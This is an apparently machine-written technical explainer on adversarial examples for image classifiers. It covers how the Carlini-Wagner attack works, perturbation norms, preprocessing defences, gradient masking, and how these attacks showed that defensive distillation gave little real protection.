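# The Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE attacks on image classifiers, and their use in testing preprocessing defences

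## Adversarial images, perturbation norms and defences that clean the input

An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013, and researchers have since published many ways to make them (attacks) and resist them (defences). The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016 searches for the smallest change that alters the label. SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent), published in 2019, tries to increase the classifier's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Either attack can reduce an unprotected image classifier's accuracy to near zero.

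Authors who propose cleaning images before classification therefore often test their method on these two attacks. The classifier fails on its own but gets most images right again with the cleaning step in front of it, and the authors conclude that the defence is robust. The two accuracy figures justify that conclusion only if the attack is strong, was run properly and targeted the whole system, including the cleaning step. Failure to find an adversarial example must also be good evidence that none exists.

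### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. Its raw output is one score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

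$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example, it is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which are then adjusted to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one number per pixel value, which is positive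 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does. The larger the number's magnitude, the more a small change to that pixel affects the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why invisible changes are enough, starting from a linear model. Suppose the lead of one class over another is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that shrinks the lead reduces it by $\epsilon m n$. For a grey image of 28×28 pixels, $n$ is 784. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the reduction is 3.9, more than enough to reverse the lead of 2 in the example above. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same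 way.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation, written $\delta$, is the changed image minus the original. Three norms are in common use as measures of its size:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. The table compares two perturbations. The first brightens one pixel of a grey image by 0.03, darkens another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged. The second changes each of the 784 pixels of a 28×28 image by 0.001.

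| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.03 and −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.001 each | 0.784 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The second perturbation is about eleven times as large as the first in the L1 norm, but smaller in the other two. The choice of norm therefore determines which changes count as small. An L1 limit favours changes concentrated on a few pixels, while an L-infinity limit lets every pixel change slightly. A defence that withstands one kind of change may fail against the other, and a limit of 0.05 in one norm has no fixed equivalent in another. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

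Papers also differ in how they report perturbation limits. Many give L-infinity limits as fractions of 255, the usual maximum pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 is about 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises the L2 distance by the number of pixels, so its L2 limit of 0.005 is not a Euclidean length of 0.005.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

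An attacker wants a small perturbation and a confident mistake, and these pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks by which of the two they optimise. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ is wrong}$$

A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation that raises the loss $L$ most without exceeding a limit $\epsilon$, where $y$ is the correct label:

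$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

In both cases the changed image must still have pixel values between 0 and 1. Either kind of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

One run of a minimum-norm attack is enough to work out a classifier's accuracy at any budget. Suppose that the attack changes the labels of five images with perturbations of size 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0. Accuracy is then 40% at a budget of 1.0 and 20% at 2.0. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as a reason to prefer such attacks. A fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each budget. However, a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, so its examples tend to lie just across the boundary between two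 classes, where a slight further change to the image may flip the label back.

Two simple fixed-budget attacks serve as standard comparisons. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the fast gradient sign method made one type of network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. Its designers built it for speed, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it was not intended as a serious test of a defence.

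Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, PGD moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points in that region and found that the restarts ended at very similar loss values.

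### The image collections

Most of the published figures come from four collections of labelled images.

| Collection | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | varies; often 299×299, colour | 268,203 at 299×299 | 1,000 |

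A defence's success on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it will work on ImageNet. MNIST images are close to pure black and white, so a cleaning step can often estimate a pixel's original value. Athalye and colleagues call MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet a much harder one, and decline to compare defences across the three datasets.

### Defences that clean the input

A preprocessing defence applies a transformation $g$ to an image $x$ before passing it to an unchanged classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. The transformation should leave ordinary images nearly as they were and remove whatever an attacker has added.

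JPEG compression is the clearest example. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) describes how the algorithm separates brightness from colour and keeps less of the colour information. It then expresses each 8×8 block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, the fine ones most heavily. Attacks tend to add fine patterns because their objective doesn't reward keeping the image's mix of patterns natural. The rounding removes many of the added patterns.

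JPEG compression counteracts small perturbations better than large ones. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied the fast gradient sign method to ImageNet pictures. At a step of 1/255, the network's average probability for its original label fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression barely helped. They also randomly shuffled the positions of the pixel changes that compression makes and added them to the attacked images. The label probabilities did not recover, so the benefit at small steps comes from the structure of the compression and not merely from disturbing the image.

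A purification defence is a preprocessing defence in which $g$ is a learned model that rebuilds a clean version of the input. The basic example is an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers and a second, the decoder, reconstructs an image from that list. Training on ordinary images teaches the networks to keep what those images have in common, and the defender hopes that compression removes the attacker's changes. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that an autoencoder trained to copy its input faithfully may copy the perturbation as well. They train theirs so that the classifier's probabilities for the rebuilt image match those for the original.

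A learned cleaning step also introduces a new weakness. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an early experiment by Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio in which an autoencoder removed adversarial noise, but the autoencoder and classifier, treated as one network, were even less robust than the classifier alone.

Adversarial training and detection are two other families of defence. In adversarial training, the trainer generates adversarial examples throughout training and adjusts the classifier's weights until it labels them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. A detector flags suspicious inputs, which the system can then reject, without changing the classifier. Accuracy does not fully describe a detector, because it can also raise false alarms on unaltered images. *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues,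 2020) suggests that these are likely to be ordinary pictures on which the classifier has low confidence. Some systems combine approaches. Vacanti and Van Looveren, for instance, use one autoencoder both to flag an image and to correct its label.

### What the attacker knows

Vacanti and Van Looveren distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, which is either a label or the class probabilities. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and gradients, but does not know about the defence. In a white-box test, the attacker also knows the defence and can use the gradients of both. If the defence makes random choices, a white-box attacker knows how it makes them but cannot predict the results.

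A "white-box attack" reported in a paper can be mistaken for a white-box test of the whole system. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network under attack. If a tester runs their attack on the bare classifier and then passes the finished images through a cleaning step, the test is grey-box, because the attacker had complete access to the classifier but not to the whole system. Qiu and colleagues exclude such tests, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

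### Why accuracy under attack is an upper limit

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly after a given attack. True robustness at a given budget is the share for which no perturbation within that budget causes an error. If the attack keeps to the budget, accuracy under attack is at least as high as true robustness. Finding one adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable. A failed search may mean that no such example exists within the budget or that the attack missed it.

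Gradient masking is a common reason that attacks miss adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Rounding in JPEG compression is a simple example, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The gradient through that step is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, as Carlini and colleagues stress, and an attacker who finds a direction in some other way can reach them.

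Searches can also miss adversarial images when the classifier has no cleaning step. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 steps of projected gradient descent from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search within the same L-infinity budget of 0.1 found a version that the network classified as a two.

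Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the gap between accuracy under attack and true worst-case accuracy over whole test sets. They translated networks into equations and inequalities so that a solver could determine exactly, for each image, whether any perturbation within the budget would cause a misclassification. For one MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.4, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%. For a network of the same design, trained and tested at a budget of 0.1, the figures were 95.9% and 95.6%. Accuracy under attack can therefore be close to the true figure or well above it, and the attack's result alone does not show which.

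Testers can't get exact answers of this kind for most large classifiers, so they usually settle for lowering the limit. One way is to run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all of them. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another succeeds on images 3 to 6, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, and together they leave 40%.

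## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds the smallest change that flips a label

An attack that often misses existing adversarial examples gives an upper limit on robustness that is too high to be useful. Carlini and Wagner made this objection in 2016 to the attacks then in use, and designed three attacks that would rarely fail. One minimises the L2 norm of the change to the image, one the L-infinity norm, and one the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to concentrate on the L2 attack, because they expect a defence that stops it to stop the other two.

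### From a constraint to a penalty

For a target class $t$, the minimum-norm problem in the L2 norm is:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ is } t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Gradient methods cannot handle the condition on the label directly. As the image changes, the label stays constant and then jumps, so it has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had worked around this in 2013 by minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance and the cross-entropy loss for the target class. Carlini and Wagner keep the weighted sum but choose the loss more carefully. They look for a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the label is $t$, and then minimise

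$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the distance term. If $c$ is very small, the minimum lies close to the original image and the label does not change. The distance term has little effect when $c$ is very large. For some value in between, the perturbation that minimizes the sum is also the smallest adversarial perturbation.

The function they settled on is a margin between logits:

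$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part of $f$ is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the second class is the target, this difference is 2. When the confidence parameter $\kappa$ is 0, $f$ falls to zero once the target's logit matches the largest of the others, and stays at zero if the target's logit rises further. The algorithm then has only the distance from the original image left to reduce (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

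With a positive $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling after the target's logit becomes the largest, until that logit exceeds every other by $\kappa$. A lead of 5 makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up, since $e^5 \approx 148$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake but also makes the perturbation larger. For an untargeted attack, the same formula measures the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong one.

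### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels and a linear classifier has two classes. The correct class leads by 1, and a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ reduces that lead by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. The gradient of this reduction is (3, 4), which has length 5. Moving along the gradient removes the lead fastest, at 5 units of lead per unit of distance. The smallest L2 change that removes the lead is therefore $1/5 = 0.2$, made up of 0.12 on the first pixel and 0.16 on the second. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule that, for a linear classifier, the smallest change is the lead divided by the length of the gradient.

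The penalty form reaches the same answer if $c$ is large enough. For a change of length $r$ along the gradient, with $\kappa = 0$, the attack minimises

$$r^2 + c \cdot \max(1 - 5r,\, 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is $2r - 5c$, which is zero at $r = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.04$, the attack stops at a length of 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the label does not change. With $c = 0.08$, it stops at 0.2, which is the boundary. Larger values of $c$ make no difference, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary and moving further would only add distance.

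With $\kappa = 1$, the attack must turn a deficit of 1 into a lead of 1. That doubles the required length to 0.4 and the required $c$ to 0.16.

| $c$ | Length of change, $\kappa = 0$ | Length of change, $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 (label unchanged) | 0.10 (label unchanged) |
| 0.08 | 0.20 (on the boundary) | 0.20 (on the boundary) |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 (target leads by 0.5) |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 (target leads by 1) |
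| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On the boundary itself the two classes tie, so an actual label change needs a minute further push.

### Keeping pixel values valid

Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The simplest is to take a gradient step and then clip any value outside the range. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image without updating the momentum.

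Another method leaves the variables unbounded and clips them only inside the loss, so that the classifier always receives a valid image. A pixel can get stuck, however, because once its variable is well above 1, small changes to the variable don't affect the clipped value. The gradient is then zero and gives the optimiser no indication that a lower value would reduce the loss.

The method they adopted replaces each pixel with a new variable $w_i$:

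$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a $w_i$ of 1 gives 0.881, and a $w_i$ of 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can therefore change $w$ without limits. Pure black and pure white would need infinite values of $w$, so Carlini's (2016) program *l2_attack.py* shrinks the pixel range slightly before converting the image to $w$.

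### Seven losses compared

The logit margin was one of seven candidates for $f$. Carlini and Wagner tested each with all three ways of handling pixel limits, on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance, they tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The table gives the mean distortion and, in brackets, the success rate when the target was a random wrong class.

| Loss | tanh variable | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
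|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$: margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$: smoothed version of $f_2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$: target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$: logarithm of target probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
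| $f_6$: margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$: smoothed version of $f_6$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attempts, which makes losses that often fail look better than they are. With the tanh variable, $f_2$ has a lower mean than the logit margin, but it succeeded on fewer than half of the instances, presumably the easier ones. Against the hardest target class, its success rate fell to 18%, while the logit margin still succeeded every time. The distortions also appear to be squared distances, so they are not comparable with the later L2 figures.

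Three of the five losses computed from softmax probabilities therefore fail often. Cross-entropy always succeeds, but it produces about a quarter more distortion than the logit margin. The remaining loss, $f_5$, comes close to the best results, although its published formula must contain a misprint because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. How the attack keeps pixels within their limits matters less than the choice of loss. For the logit margin, clipping after each step did slightly better than the tanh variable.

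Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to the difficulty of choosing $c$. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. They report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a rise of about 524,000-fold, which they round to a million.

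No single $c$ works at both ends of that path. With squared distance, the search settles where twice the length of the change equals $c$ times the size of the gradient. Maintaining a change of length 0.1 requires a $c$ of about 210,000 when the gradient is $2^{-20}$, but only 0.4 when it is $2^{-1}$. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the distance term has little effect and the optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest. For $f_4$, the average constant that worked was indeed about a million. The gradient of the logit margin changes much less along the way, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

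This explanation fits $f_4$ well but does not seem to fit cross-entropy, to which Carlini and Wagner also apply it. With two classes, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the logit margin multiplied by one minus the target's probability. The target's probability is tiny at the original image, so this factor is close to 1 and the gradient is not small. A more likely reason for the extra distortion is that cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the image past the boundary after the label has flipped. In the two-pixel example, a $c$ of 0.16 moves the image to the boundary at 0.2 with either loss. Doubling $c$ leaves the logit-margin solution at 0.2 but moves the cross-entropy solution to about 0.3.

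### Searching for the constant

Real networks are not linear, and the size of the perturbation depends on $c$ even with the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner varied $c$ from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but those larger values produced larger perturbations than necessary. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest obtainable with any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

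The search for $c$ is a modified binary search. Carlini's program starts at 0.001 and multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. In the two-pixel example, where the threshold is 0.08, it would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.055, 0.0775, 0.08875, 0.083125 and so on. The program keeps the closest successful image from any step of any run, and it counts an image as successful only if the target leads by the full $\kappa$.

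For each $c$, the Adam optimiser adjusts $w$, scaling the step for each variable according to running averages of its recent gradients. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but much more slowly. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

Gradient descent can still settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner describe starting from several random points around the original image, no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini's program omits this step and starts every run from the unchanged image. Two tests that both name the Carlini-Wagner attack may therefore differ in how thorough their search was, in addition to any differences caused by their toolkits' default settings.

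The last step corrects for rounding. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, while the optimiser works with continuous numbers. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level and disappears when the image is saved. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method are normally big enough to survive rounding, but the Carlini-Wagner attack makes such small changes that rounding can undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner round every value to the nearest level and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel at a time until it works again. This repair never failed, and they report all their attacks' success rates on the rounded images.

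Trying twenty values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, while the fast gradient sign method takes one. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing $c$ to save time, but a value that works for one image may fail on another or distort it more than necessary.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

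The L0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack on the whole image, then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed to lowering $f$. The attack then takes the pixel that contributed least, resets it to its original value, holds it there, and reruns the L2 attack on the rest. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. Each run starts from the previous solution to save time. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, is simpler but left about 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

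The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, a gradient step on the norm reduces only the first. The second may then become the largest, and the search can oscillate without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below $\tau$, they lower $\tau$ by 10% and continue from the current solution. The search stops when it can no longer bring every change below $\tau$.

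### How it compared with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They targeted a random wrong class, and also tried every wrong class to find the easiest and hardest to reach. For the L2 norm, they compared their attack with DeepFool, which is untargeted. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, makes the smallest change that would flip the linear version's label, and repeats until the network's label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure may miss the smallest perturbation. For the L-infinity norm, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version that takes many small steps.

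The table gives mean perturbation sizes. The success rate was 100% unless brackets show otherwise, and the means leave out failures.

| Norm and attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2: Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2: DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
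| L-infinity: Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L-infinity: fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| L-infinity: iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack's advantage is clearest in the L2 norm. DeepFool's perturbations were about one and a half times as large on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10. On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, the average perturbation was 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

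The Carlini-Wagner attack has a smaller advantage under the L-infinity metric. The iterative gradient sign method also succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and it found smaller perturbations for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, which contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer examples in every comparison. They also write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label. This changes each pixel by one level out of 255, or about 0.004, which matches their average for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks needed larger changes, averaging 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class.

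With randomly chosen target labels on MNIST, the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changed 45 and 56. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, choosing them using the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel. It examines pairs of pixels, which made it too slow to run on ImageNet.

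The Carlini-Wagner attacks found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks but ran more slowly. In the L2 and L-infinity norms, they typically took 10 to 100 times as long, though never more than a few minutes per image. Three years later, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) still called the L2 version the most effective L2 attack in the literature, but said they had designed a new one because it was slow. Newer attacks have since done slightly better. Cinà and colleagues tested attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with at most 2,000 passes through the network, and scored each attack against the best combined result of all of them. The best versions of Carlini-Wagner scored about 96%, the leading attacks about 99% and DeepFool 67%.

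### The defence that seemed to work

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Unlike a preprocessing defence, it leaves the input alone and changes how the classifier is trained. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

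$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, whereas the ordinary softmax gives the first class 0.844.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to the classes for each training image. These "soft labels" contain more information than the correct class alone. They may show, for instance, that a badly written 7 also resembles a 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same high temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 before putting that network into use.

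Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier, whose output would change less when the input changes. They tested it by running JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image and letting the attack change up to 112 values. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose.

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
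|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients available to an attacker shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, and Papernot and colleagues attributed the network's resilience to this reduction. In a follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that defensive distillation also protected against the fast gradient sign method.

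### Why the earlier attacks failed

The tiny gradients are a side effect of the change in temperature. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to match its training labels by making the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, about 80 times as much. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales these large logits down.

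The softmax then saturates. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 2 in an ordinary network and by 160 in a distilled one. The distilled network gives the other class a probability of about $e^{-160}$, or $3 \times 10^{-70}$. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the probability also rounds to zero, so an attack that uses it has no direction to follow, even though the logits still respond to the pixels.

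This was enough to stop both DeepFool and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, as well as the probability-based version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used. Carlini and Wagner could make the attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again either by switching to the logit margin or by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Both changes restore a usable gradient without making the perturbation more powerful.

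Two attacks failed for other reasons. The original version of JSMA works on logits, so its gradients don't vanish, but it treats every logit as equally important. It will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class's probability would stay near zero. Distillation magnifies the logits, which makes this mistake worse. The fast gradient sign method also starts with zero gradients, but dividing the logits by $T$ did not make it work, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

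A small repair to JSMA had already defeated the defence. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by $T$, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The unmodified attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time against a distilled MNIST network trained at temperature 100. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner caution that their modifications favoured the distilled network in this comparison, but the result gives no evidence that distillation had made the classifier harder to fool.

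### The full attack on distilled networks

The logit-margin attack does not need this repair because it does not use the softmax. Carlini and Wagner retrained the distilled networks at temperature 100 and ran their three attacks, each of which succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distances show how much larger the changes to the images had to be.

| Network | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
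|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where it roughly doubled the distance needed to flip the label. The perturbations were still very small. A distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.011, or less than three levels out of 255.

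They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the mean distance that the L2 attack needed did not depend on the temperature (the correlation was −0.05), so higher temperatures had hindered JSMA without moving the adversarial examples further away.

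### High-confidence examples and the transfer test

Carlini and Wagner defeated distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one network also fools another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore build the image on an undefended network and submit it to the defended one.

Examples that barely cross the first network's boundary are unlikely to fool the second network, because its boundary will lie in a slightly different place. A higher $\kappa$ pushes the image deeper into the target class, which leaves a margin for the difference between the networks.

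To measure this effect, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and made adversarial examples on one with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40. The share that also fooled the other network rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Raising $\kappa$ also required larger perturbations, so transfer at $\kappa = 40$ is weaker evidence than a direct attack that very small changes can fool a network.

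The transfer test can expose gradient masking. If a direct attack fails on a defended network, but images made on an undefended network fool it, then adversarial examples exist and the direct attack failed to find them. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every proposed defence against both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples from an unprotected network. The confidence parameter also affects how often adversarial images still fool the network after a cleaning step.

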